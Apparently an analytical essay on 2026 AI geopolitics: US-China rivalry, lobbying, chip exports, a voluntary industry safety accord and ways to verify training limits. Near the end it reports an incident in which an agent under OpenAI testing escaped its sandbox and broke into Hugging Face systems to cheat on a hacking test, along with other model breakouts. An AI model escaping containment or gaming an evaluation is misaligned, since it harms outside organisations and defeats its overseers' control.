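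A narrow agreement may be more feasible than a general slowdown. At a forum in Hong Kong reported in December, Gao Wen, who sits on a national committee that advises on AI strategy, said that "development is paramount" but accepted restrictions on systems that could exceed their design limits or rewrite their own goals. In his most recent essay, Amodei asks for a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, which would partly overlap with those restrictions. Gong Ke, who heads a government-linked AI institute, wanted evidence and markets to set the pace, along with compulsory reporting of accidents. The hard part, as Xue Lan of Tsinghua University noted, is that a company may not know in advance when its model will cross a limit.

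Zeng Yi, a prominent scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, goes further in China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026), subtitled "Better slow than sorry". He regards AGI as a useful tool but says superintelligence might become malevolent and hard to control. State media published this seven months before they attacked Amodei. Caution about superintelligence is evidently acceptable in China, at least when it doesn't come with a request from an American company.

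### States without a leading developer

Most countries have no company near the frontier, so their governments don't decide whether to allow the race. The threat to their sovereignty is dependence on models, chips and cloud services that another country controls. The brief ban on two Anthropic models in June made that dependence more obvious.

Frazier distinguishes "strong" AI sovereignty, in which a country gets all its data, computing power, talent and energy for AI at home, from "weak" sovereignty, in which trusted allies control some of these. Most countries had settled for the weak kind, but he expects them to move towards the strong kind because someone could exploit their reliance on any foreign input.

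Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, propose a way to measure this. They judge a country's national power in AI partly by the total computing power it can use, and its sovereignty by the share of that total it controls itself. (They also count frontier models in the same way.) Suppose a country owns one unit of computing power and rents the rest abroad:

| Situation | Own computing | Rented computing | Total | Sovereignty |
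|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1 | 1 | 2 | 50% |
| After renting more | 1 | 3 | 4 | 25% |
| After the supplier cuts it off | 1 | 0 | 1 | 100% |

Renting doubles the country's power but halves its sovereignty. If the supplier then cuts the country off, its sovereignty rises to 100% just as it becomes weakest, so the sovereignty percentage is useful only alongside the country's total power.

The model also describes how countries get drawn into competition. A country that uses more AI runs short of chips, electricity, water or skilled workers. It invests to relieve the shortage, and when the new capacity arrives, often years later, demand grows again. As its AI power grows, a security dilemma leads its rival to invest too. Either side can also try to damage what the other has built. Growth levels off when a country runs out of resources at home and abroad.

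The need for physical inputs helps explain why governments that never mention AGI still compete for power stations and chip factories. But Clancy and Naugle assume from the start that AI becomes an instrument of national power, so their model isn't evidence that it will. They haven't yet turned it into a numerical simulation, and it leaves out the danger AI itself might pose. Frazier worries that the loop is self-fulfilling, because defensive investment also reduces cooperation.

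Countries that fear dependence can subsidise a developer of their own. France and the European Union have backed Mistral, a Paris company. Frazier notes that President Macron used an international AI summit in February 2025 to attract investors to the company and promised to simplify European regulation. Naver in South Korea and Siam AI in Thailand have asked for state support on similar grounds. A national developer can keep sensitive data at home and work better in the local language, but it is much less likely to win a race to AGI. The EU's plan for giant AI data centres, announced at the same summit, would raise €20 billion over several years, about 3% of what the four American companies plan to spend in 2026 alone.

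A national champion also gives a government a reason to regulate lightly, even if it is far behind. In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the most general AI models in the EU's draft AI Act, partly to protect companies such as Mistral. They were making the sovereignty argument on a smaller scale, with the United States as the rival.

The binding rules passed anyway, and Europe now influences foreign developers mainly through regulation. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents, test a model, order the developer to reduce a serious risk, and restrict the model or remove it from the European market. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No American federal law gives officials powers this strong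 over the same companies.

But, like Washington's control over releases, they do little against a developer that doesn't release its best model. The Commission would also hurt European businesses if it removed a model they relied on. Europe can therefore make the models its citizens use safer, but it has little power over the race to build them. The Netherlands has more direct influence, because the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that factories need to produce the most advanced chips. The Netherlands could slow every frontier developer at once, but only by defying the United States, the ally its defence depends on.

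The remaining option is to rely on an ally and hope for good terms. In its last days, the Biden administration wrote a rule that sorted countries into three groups: 18 close partners with almost free access to American chips, a large middle group with limited access, and about 25 adversaries with almost none. The Trump administration scrapped the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply. The reversal may have relieved countries in the middle group, but it also showed them that their access could change with an American election.

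The United Arab Emirates has gone furthest in this direction by hosting American data centres. It gains computing power and some importance to Washington, though the chips and the models remain American. It also takes on the risks of siding with the United States. Clancy and Naugle recount that Iran attacked two Amazon data centres there on 1 March 2026 and later threatened to destroy a $30 billion one planned for OpenAI and its partners.

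## Is rivalry the real reason for American policy?

American officials usually mention China when they explain why they won't slow their AI companies down. They may well mean it, but a government can have several reasons for a policy and give only the one that sounds best.

Knowing the real reason for American policy helps predict what the government will do next. A reliable agreement with Beijing should change officials' minds if they tolerate the race because they fear China, but it would change little if they tolerate it because a slowdown would hurt the stock market.

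### Four explanations

Apart from fear of China, there are three common explanations. Companies may have lobbied for light rules. Officials may want to protect the investment, jobs and share prices that depend on AI. Or they may dislike regulation in general, including regulation of AI.

| Explanation | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of China | Light rules for American developers and tight limits on what China can buy | Selling China the chips it lacks |
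| Company lobbying | Policy follows what the leading companies ask for | Refusing a request that most of them share |
| Economic interest | Officials protect AI investment and sales, including exports | Accepting large business losses for the sake of security |
| Opposition to regulation as such | Officials reject binding rules even where China is irrelevant | Frequent interference in companies by other means |

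More than one of these explanations can be true, and different officials may have different motives. All four predict light regulation, so most of what the government has done doesn't show which are correct. The useful evidence comes from the few cases where their predictions differ.

### The policy record

In January 2025 Trump ordered his staff to draw up a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) notes that they published it in July as "America's AI Action Plan", with "Winning the Race" on the cover. So rivalry was the official justification from the start. But Trump also defended the policy on other grounds. At an event that July he compared AI to a baby, said the country had to "let that baby thrive", and complained of "foolish rules", according to Engadget's *Trump postpones AI oversight executive order*.

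The dispute over state AI laws is a better test of whether rivalry drives policy. In May 2025 the House of Representatives voted for a ten-year ban on state AI regulation. Supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose the race to China, as the legal scholar Gilad Abiri recounts in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Many of those senators also wanted to beat China, so that goal evidently didn't commit them to deregulation.

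In December 2025 Trump pursued much the same aim by executive order. He told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws his administration considered too burdensome. In March 2026 the White House released a legislative framework in which it asked Congress to override burdensome state laws with a single national standard.

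Fifty different sets of state rules could slow a company down, so rivalry gives some reason for these steps. But the December order singled out a Colorado law against discrimination by algorithms in decisions such as hiring and lending. That law has little effect on how fast a company can train a frontier model, and a government that only wanted to reach AGI before China could have left it alone. Opposition to regulation explains the choice of that law better, and lobbying may too, since OpenAI and Google had both complained about state AI laws in March 2025.

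At the federal level, the government's rules for new models have stayed voluntary. The June 2026 order on early access gives officials no authority to block a launch, as Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) points out. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company promised to:

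- monitor its models during training and use, especially for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and chemistry, and make sure they don't break into computer systems in unintended ways
- give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work
- have an independent outside auditor or evaluator check them as well
- put an independent committee of its board in charge of seeing that problems get fixed.

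The Accord creates no new legal requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding", according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Accord also sets up no common auditor or single method of testing, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. It goes further than the June order by covering models during training as well as before release. But the auditors report to the company's board, so the government may never see what they find. None of the four promises limits how fast a company may develop AI.

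Fear of China doesn't easily explain why the Accord is voluntary. If the companies keep their promises, a law requiring the same audits would slow them down very little. Officials might reply that laws are hard to change and the technology is moving quickly. The signatories did agree that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as AI develops, according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

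### How companies used the race with China

American technology companies used China as an argument against regulation well before most officials had heard of AGI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* gives the history, based on a forthcoming academic paper that the article's author wrote with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell.

Mark Zuckerberg made an early version of the argument that regulation would help China in 2018. He appeared before the Senate after Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained the data of millions of Facebook users, and warned that if Congress restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, American companies would "fall behind Chinese competitors". Two years earlier he had jogged around Tiananmen Square while trying to win over the Chinese government. By 2019 the AI Now Institute had found that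 the loudest warnings of an AI arms race came mostly from the technology industry and the defence establishment.

Palantir, which sells data software to armies, and Scale AI, another defence company, both urged the Pentagon to spend more on AI to counter China. The day after attending Trump's second inauguration, Scale's Alexandr Wang told him in a full-page newspaper advertisement that "America Must Win the AI War." The Pentagon's request for AI funding had already risen from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In roughly the same period, Palantir had won contracts worth up to $10 billion and Scale AI had won one worth $249 million. This doesn't prove that the lobbying worked, because the armed forces had their own reasons for wanting AI.

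By 2025 the frontier developers were making the same case. When the White House asked for advice on its Action Plan, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Abiri points out that OpenAI used the same document to propose a voluntary partnership with the government and object to the growing number of state laws. Google described a "global AI competition" and asked for federal law to override state laws on frontier models. Anthropic also spoke of American dominance, but it wanted the government to become better at testing powerful models. The companies therefore used rivalry with China to support whichever policies they wanted, including more oversight in Anthropic's case.

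People who use the argument say it works. Responsible Statecraft reports that the investor Marc Andreessen has said officials who at first favour regulating AI change their position when he brings up China. Samm Sacks of New America told Transformer it is an "open secret" in Washington that attaching the word "China" to a proposal gets it done. Lobbyists have a motive to exaggerate their influence, but Sacks, who criticises the practice, does not.

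The AI industry also spends on elections. American Mission, the conservative arm of the industry campaign group Leading the Future, spent about $1.77 million supporting three candidates in the 2026 primaries. Transformer notes that two of those races were never close, so the money probably did more to win goodwill than to decide the results.

But companies didn't invent all of the fear of China. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a January 2025 account by Axios reporters of their private conversations with senior Biden officials. The officials said every decision was meant to stop China winning and that "nothing else matters". If China had been only a public excuse, they would have had no need to repeat it in private.

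Those officials also took steps that companies disliked, such as restricting exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, at a cost to Nvidia. Transformer traces the policy to a small group of officials and researchers, including Jason Matheny, who had studied threats to human survival at Oxford. Many people in these circles believed that whoever reached AGI first would dominate permanently. (Transformer discloses that its main funder also paid for some of the research institutes involved.) The race argument therefore came from people who were worried about AI as well as from people who wanted to sell it.

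### The order that Trump cancelled

The best recent evidence on lobbying is the first version of the order on early access, which Trump refused to sign on 21 May 2026. Gold and Holmes (2026) report in *White House postpones executive order on AI* that some companies wanted a 14-day review instead of the draft's 90 days. The review would have been voluntary, and the draft explicitly ruled out compulsory licensing.

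That morning David Sacks, who had left his job as Trump's AI czar in March, called the president to object. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* says he warned that the order would slow innovation and hurt the country in its race with China. He also feared that a later administration might make the review compulsory. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had called too. Musk denied it, and Meta said Zuckerberg spoke to Trump only after the decision.

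The industry was not united on the order. Semafor's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order* reports that OpenAI supported it. The 30-day review that Trump accepted twelve days later was still longer than some companies wanted. PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reports that by the end of June the industry was "reeling" from the government's new interest in vetting models, and that some executives missed the Biden administration's approach. This makes it hard to argue that the government simply does what AI companies want.

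Fear of China can't be separated from economic interest in this episode, because Trump heard both arguments. Engadget reports that the callers told him the review might slow a technology that the American economy now depends on. Trump said that the United States was "leading China", and NTD's *Trump Postpones Executive Order on AI* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI was bringing in "a lot of jobs".

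Opposition to regulation also played a part. In CyberScoop's *Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*, a former federal official who had seen the draft said the administration had put itself in a difficult position by condemning "guardrails" so often, because it had no other word for the security tests it now wanted.

### Can a self-serving argument be right?

Abiri's *Mutually Assured Deregulation* is the fullest case against using China as a reason to deregulate. He calls the belief that a country must give up safety rules to win the race the "Regulation Sacrifice". He accepts national security as the goal but says deregulation would achieve it only if a lead in AI lasted, safety rules greatly slowed innovation, and being ahead without safeguards made the country safer. He thinks all three claims are false.

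On the first, he points out that the gap between American and Chinese models on one set of tests shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. But even a short lead could be decisive if AI greatly speeds up AI research, which is the possibility that worries advocates of racing.

His evidence that rules don't slow innovation is weaker. He argues that environmental standards helped create the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. But a limit on exhaust fumes gives people a reason to buy a different car, while a rule that delays a training run doesn't obviously create demand for anything. His argument that clear rules can reduce legal uncertainty, which also slows companies down, is stronger.

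The third part of his argument is the strongest. Without safeguards, criminals and hostile states can get hold of dangerous models, and a country may build AI it can't control. Either would harm the leading country, however far ahead it was.

Abiri thinks the belief survives because it suits companies that want freedom and politicians who want a simple story. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* compares the industry's lobbying with earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge exaggerated a foreign threat. A well-known exaggeration of this kind was the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when the US Air Force and several politicians warned that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the United States was ahead.

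However, an argument can serve someone's interests and still be sound. If the person making it stands to benefit, that is a reason to look for evidence from someone else. Zuckerberg's warning sounded self-serving in 2018, but Epoch AI and CAISI, neither of which sells AI models, have since found that Chinese developers are close behind American ones.

Those measurements confirm the companies' claim that China is close, but not their claim that a safety rule would let it win. Companies know much better than anyone else how long a particular rule would delay them, so their interest in the answer is a good reason to doubt their estimates.

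Critics can overstate their case too. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that the story of China racing to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". That fits the Chinese government's public position reasonably well, but several Chinese companies say openly that they want AGI. American talk of a race may also help make the story true by persuading China to join one.

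### The pacing dispute

In September 2026 the companies asked for slower AI development and the government said no. On 12 September Dario Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that AI should develop slowly enough for safety work to keep up, though he didn't ask anyone to stop training models. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) describes the three steps he proposed. First, companies would let independent evaluators work inside them. Then AI companies in democratic countries would coordinate with one another. Finally, governments, including authoritarian ones, would reach agreements that each side could verify, or that were narrow enough that cheating wouldn't bring a decisive military advantage.

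Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, supported him, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI slowdown push faces political and competitive hurdles*. The four men lead most of the main American developers.

Trump rejected the idea the next day. AP's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* reports that he blamed "negative forces" for raising dangers "that won't happen", and said he wanted to keep America's lead over China. House Speaker Mike Johnson said on 15 September that the country couldn't have a moratorium "because then we will lose our edge to China", though Amodei hadn't proposed one. Johnson added that companies could slow down on their own if they wanted to.

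This counts against the idea that the government simply obeys the industry. If it did, it would have agreed, or at least helped the companies to coordinate. The companies can't easily coordinate alone, as Johnson suggested, because any company that slows down by itself loses ground to the others, and competition law makes it risky for them to agree to slow down together.

Amodei had himself helped to spread the argument that Trump and Johnson used against him. In 2023 he told Congress that a pause in American development would only hand power to "adversaries who do not share our values". By 2026 politicians were making the argument on their own, and he could no longer persuade them to limit it.

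Some people think pacing would serve the companies anyway. David Sacks told them to stop presenting their proposal as "purely altruistic", and Garekar reports that other Trump allies also called it self-serving. If all the leading developers slowed down together, each could spend less without falling behind. Amodei's proposed chip controls and measures against copying would hold back Chinese competitors that charge much less. New safety standards might also be harder for small companies to meet. Nolan reports that smaller developers were already unhappy with the private framework the largest ones agreed with the White House in August.

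These are fair reasons to doubt the companies' motives, but they make the government's refusal harder to attribute to lobbying. The more pacing would have benefited the leading companies, the more likely a government under their influence would have been to accept it.

A proponent of the lobbying explanation could answer that a company loses little by publicly supporting a slowdown it expects the president to reject. The Business Times' *‘Whoever wins AI wins’* raises doubts about how far the executives would slow their most profitable products. The companies also got the part of the plan that would burden them least. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, called Amodei's moves "pretty sensible" and said that his use of independent observers could be a model for the industry. Two weeks later, the use of outside evaluators was one of the four promises in the Accord.

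A slowdown might save developers money by letting them train fewer models, but Nvidia would sell fewer chips and investors in data centres would earn less. The refusal is therefore evidence against the claim that developers control policy, but much weaker evidence against the claim that chipmakers and investors influence it.

Trump gave another reason for not wanting new rules. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), he posted on 14 September that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". This is close to the sovereignty argument's fourth premise, that the state can still command its companies later. It suggests that he relies on that premise as well as on fear of China.

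### Selling chips to China

Chinese developers lack advanced chips more than anything else. Slowing AI development in America and selling these chips to China would both shrink the American lead, so a government that rejects one to stay ahead of China should normally reject the other.

The Trump administration has loosened several of the chip export controls it inherited. In July 2025, the same month it published its AI Action Plan, it agreed to let Nvidia resume sales to China of the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to meet earlier limits. It then planned to let Nvidia and AMD sell chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue, according to Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025). In December, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, it agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers.

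By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Tencent could buy 150,000 of them and Alibaba 75,000, and both companies are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. None of the chips had shipped by May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. The licences may therefore have done little for Chinese AI so far, but they show how many chips Washington was willing to let Chinese companies buy.

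Officials defend selling chips as a way of beating China. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. If they write their software for Nvidia's chips, they have less reason to buy Huawei's, and Huawei has less money to improve them. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, supports controls on the most advanced chips but also sees an advantage in other countries building their AI on American technology. David Sacks used the same reasoning when he defended chip sales to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, citing the need "to win the AI race", according to Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*.

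The defence is coherent, but it works only if China lets itself become dependent. Chinese officials have told companies to avoid some Nvidia chips to prevent this. Transformer's *Don't fall for China's chip propaganda* suggests that Beijing was partly bluffing about not needing the H20, in the hope that Washington would offer something better. If so, each concession could lead China to demand another. Dependence would also take years to build, while China could train models on the chips as soon as they were installed. Amodei said that selling such chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country".

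The defence also redefines winning as American companies supplying most of the world's AI. Selling chips to a rival makes sense if that is the aim, because every sale adds to those companies' share. It makes much less sense if the aim is to reach AGI first and a few months could decide the outcome. An official who defends chip sales as a way to gain market share can't consistently reject a short slowdown because America must reach AGI first.

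The government hasn't abandoned chip controls. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese developers renting restricted chips in data centres abroad. A week later it added Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, to its list of foreign companies that need a licence to buy American technology. Megaspeed was a large Nvidia customer and had already been accused of helping restricted chips reach China.

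These steps are consistent with fear of China, but they came during a scandal. Huang had resigned after acknowledging an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. A president who put rivalry with China first would at least have let Nvidia's board finish its investigation before pressing it to rehire him.

### Which explanations does the record weaken?

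Fear of China can't be the whole explanation for Trump's policy. Apart from the chip licences, the main evidence is that Biden's officials shared this fear but acted differently, keeping advanced chips from China and requiring developers to report their safety tests. The fear explains some politicians' positions better than others. Johnson opposed a moratorium because of China and later supported adding chip restrictions to a defence bill, as someone mainly worried about China would.

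The record also weakens the simple version of the lobbying explanation. The government rejected the call for pacing, suspended two of Anthropic's models in June, and tried to shut the company out of defence work. Influence seems to depend on access to the president. Sacks helped to stop an order that OpenAI supported, and Huang got permission to sell chips that Amodei wanted to keep from China.

Opposition to regulation helps to explain the voluntary Accord and the attack on state laws. But the administration is willing to interfere in business. It has bought shares in dozens of companies and pressed Nvidia's directors to rehire their chief executive. Trump seems to object more to permanent rules, which would limit him as well as the companies.

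Economic interest is the best explanation, since it can account for both the refusal to slow down and the chip sales. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft plan to invest the equivalent of more than 2% of the American economy in 2026, and any president would hesitate to put that spending at risk. A cut would affect the economy less than this figure implies, because much of the money pays for imported equipment. But economic interest is also the hardest explanation to disprove, because almost any lenient decision helps some company's share price. It also doesn't explain the suspension of Anthropic's models or the November chip rule, both of which threatened American companies' sales for the sake of security.

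## What would lead a government to restrain its own developers?

A government that tolerates a race because it fears a rival or worries about the stock market has little reason to change course until those fears change. An agreement with the rival could change them, provided each side could check that the other was complying. An accident that frightened officials, or voters who punished leaders for letting the race go on, could also change them. In the second half of 2026 the United States had talks with China, a serious accident and an election that went against the president's party, but none of these had slowed its developers by early December.

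### A reciprocal agreement

An agreement makes one country's restraint depend on the other's. In the two-country model, a country does better to hold back once its rival is likely enough to do the same. An agreement changes that likelihood only if it covers the speed of development. Promises on other subjects may build trust, but they don't reduce either country's risk of coming second.

On 24 September, during Xi Jinping's state visit, Trump ruled out AI guardrails with China, saying he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China felt the same, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026). Within two days, however, both governments had announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026)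 quotes the White House fact sheet, which calls the talks the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue". The Chinese version, in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), describes the same two steps but uses the term "artificial intelligence".

Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice premier, lead the US-China dialogue on AI. They held a first session in September, according to the Chinese commerce ministry's statement in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Both men also lead their countries' trade talks. This could help if Washington wanted to ease chip controls in return for limits on AI, but it also means a quarrel over tariffs could end the AI talks.

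The incident channel is still vague. Bessent has suggested that the two sides could discuss how to respond to uncontrollable AI agents or to the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups (Yeni Şafak, *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance*). But Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would be serious enough to report. By mid-November the governments still hadn't said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

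On 10 November Bessent said he also expected the two countries to exchange their best methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. This would be useful groundwork, because two governments can't agree to stop at a dangerous ability unless they measure it the same way. The official Chinese account of the summit that followed doesn't mention such an exchange.

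Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", as quoted in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. In the Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says only that the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control.

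The leaders could put a principle in writing when they wanted to. On the same day, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", according to News' *Trump, Xi agreed humans must stay in charge of AI military decisions* (2026).

| Subject | Who announced it, and how | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue on risks and benefits | Both governments, in writing, September | Any required outcome |
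| Incident channel | Both governments, in writing, September | Which incidents count, and what follows an alert |
| Exchange of testing methods | Bessent, in a speech, 10 November | Confirmation from China |
| AI under human control | Xi, in China's account of the Shenzhen meeting | Any specific rule |
| Humans in major military decisions | Bessent, on television, 20 November | A text, definitions and a way to check |
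| "Joint guardrails" on AI | Trump, to reporters, 20 November | All details |

The military understanding is the most specific of the unwritten items, but it still leaves a lot open. The Czech site Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation at the start or would have to confirm every strike. It also notes that Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions about nuclear weapons in human hands, so the new understanding extends that idea to a wider range of operations. Humans might also be involved without deciding much. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that without clear limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on whatever the machine recommends.

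Trump himself went furthest, telling reporters that the problem with super intelligence was that "it may be too super" and that he and Xi would therefore set up some joint guardrails. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China. This was a real change from his position in September, although days earlier he had told the summit that nobody would "stifle SI".

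None of these steps limits how fast either country develops AI. Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American developers still needed to keep their lead. By early December neither government had announced a commitment to slow down or published the guardrails. Trump and Xi expected to meet again that month at the G20 summit in Miami.

A hotline might still prevent a war, for example by letting one government explain to another that a cyberattack came from a runaway AI agent and not from its army. But making the race less dangerous would also slightly weaken the case for ending it. A hotline could encourage restraint only by getting governments used to sharing bad news, since a government that reports its accidents truthfully is easier to believe when it reports its training runs.

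### Could each side check the other?

Before relying on an agreement to slow down, each government would want to know that the other was not hiding any large training runs and that its declared runs stayed within the limits.

Suppose the two countries had to declare every run of more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as a multiplication). On 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which date from 2022, such a run would take about a month and draw roughly 140 megawatts, more power than 100,000 American homes use. On 10,000 chips it would take most of a year. Inspectors would therefore look for many chips or a long run. They would also have to inspect often, because a developer with enough chips could start and finish a run between quarterly visits.

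Counting chips is the most practical place to start. Only a few factories can make the most advanced chips, so governments could compare factory records with the number of chips that inspectors find in data centres. This needs no new technology. But smuggled chips would be missing from the records, and the United States would need access to Chinese factories to count the chips that Huawei designs.

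Governments can also find large data centres today. Satellites can photograph the buildings, cooling equipment and power lines, and electricity records can show how much power a site uses. These methods work badly when the chips are spread across many small sites, because a site with 10,000 chips needs only about 14 megawatts and may look like any other data centre from above.

A chip could also help to prove where it is. A trusted server would send it a signal and time the reply. Because the signal can't travel faster than light, a quick reply means the chip is nearby. A round trip of 10 milliseconds through optical fibre places it within about 1,000 kilometres, which is precise enough to tell Texas from Shanghai. But the check fails if the owner can copy the secret code that identifies the chip and use it to reply from another machine. Making a chip that protects its code from a government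 with physical possession of it is much harder than timing a signal.

None of this shows whether the chips are being used to train a model or to answer customers' requests. The traffic between chips offers a clue, because traditional training needs thousands of them to exchange data constantly, while a small group can handle a customer's request on its own. A treaty could therefore limit the connections between groups of chips. But developers now also train models by having them attempt many problems and rewarding the good attempts, and much of that work looks like answering customers' requests.

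Inspectors could instead check a developer's records by rerunning parts of the training. The developer would save copies of the model at regular intervals, and an inspector would rerun randomly chosen intervals to see whether each produced the next saved copy. If the developer had falsified 5% of the intervals, checking 50 of them would catch it about 92% of the time. The inspector needs only a small fraction of the original computing power, but a rerun may differ slightly from the saved copy even if the developer is honest, which could make some cheating harder to detect.

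This method has larger problems too. It works only on the chips a developer declares, so someone would still have to find any undeclared ones. The inspector would also have to handle the model and its training data, which the developer most wants to keep from a rival. The two countries could build a sealed computer that runs the check and reports only whether the developer passed, but each would have to trust that the other hadn't tampered with it. Rival states haven't tried anything like this on a frontier model.

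Better algorithms would weaken a limit on computing power even if all these methods worked. If researchers found a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computing power, a limit of 10^26 operations would permit a much more dangerous model than the negotiators had in mind. The two governments would need to lower the limit regularly, and each reduction would bring more data centres under inspection.

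The verification methods that are ready could support a narrow agreement, such as one to declare the largest sites and open them to visits, but not yet a promise to stop a particular kind of research. A narrow agreement might still be worth having if cheating required a country to build a second, hidden AI industry, which would be expensive and take years.

A government also has to be able to inspect its own companies. Washington couldn't truthfully assure Beijing that no American developer was running a secret project if it relied on voluntary reports. Requiring domestic audits is therefore useful preparation for an international agreement, and the government can start without waiting for China.

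### A serious incident

An accident can persuade a government that racing is more dangerous than it thought. This is most likely to lead to restraint if the rival draws the same conclusion, because one government that doubts the danger is enough to keep a race going. But an accident may also show how useful the technology is. AI agents that can break into a company's computers without being told to are alarming, but a general might also see them as a weapon his country should have first.

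The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, is the best test so far. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models when an agent they powered escaped from its sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it off the internet. It then broke into Hugging Face's systems to try to cheat on the test, according to an OpenAI statement reported in FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack*. Soon afterwards, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken out of test environments three times and gained access to other organisations' systems.

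OpenAI said that an internal research model it never intended to release was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face incident, according to Reuters' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident*. A company could therefore follow Trump's June order on pre-release reviews and still have this kind of accident.

The government's first response was mild. Nearly two weeks after the disclosures, the White House said it was monitoring the situation, and Trump indicated that he was considering controls, according to Outlook Business' *Why Trump's Tech Ties Are Under Fire After Rogue AI Attacks*. Critics came from both sides, including Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, who normally opposes government agencies but said the country needed at least a "rudimentary framework" for regulating AI.

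Two members of Congress, Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, cited the incident when they introduced a bill to make developers build "kill switches" that could shut their models down quickly. In September the Republican senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry and called OpenAI "reckless" for continuing its tests after it had noticed rogue behaviour. He gave the company until 1 October to answer 16 questions. AP's *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that another senator, Chris Van Hollen, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies immediate access to the information they would need to judge its models. The agencies presumably did not already have that information.

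OpenAI asked for mandatory national rules, including testing standards and incident reporting, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. Congress had passed no such rules by early December.

Executive policy changed a little. The White House Accord of 29 September includes a promise to prevent models from breaking into other systems in unintended ways, apparently in response to the summer's accidents. On 3 December the administration and the companies agreed on deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Each company is to form an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. The incident channel with China may also be a response to the accidents, since Bessent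 mentioned runaway agents among the dangers. Neither government has publicly linked the channel to Hugging Face.

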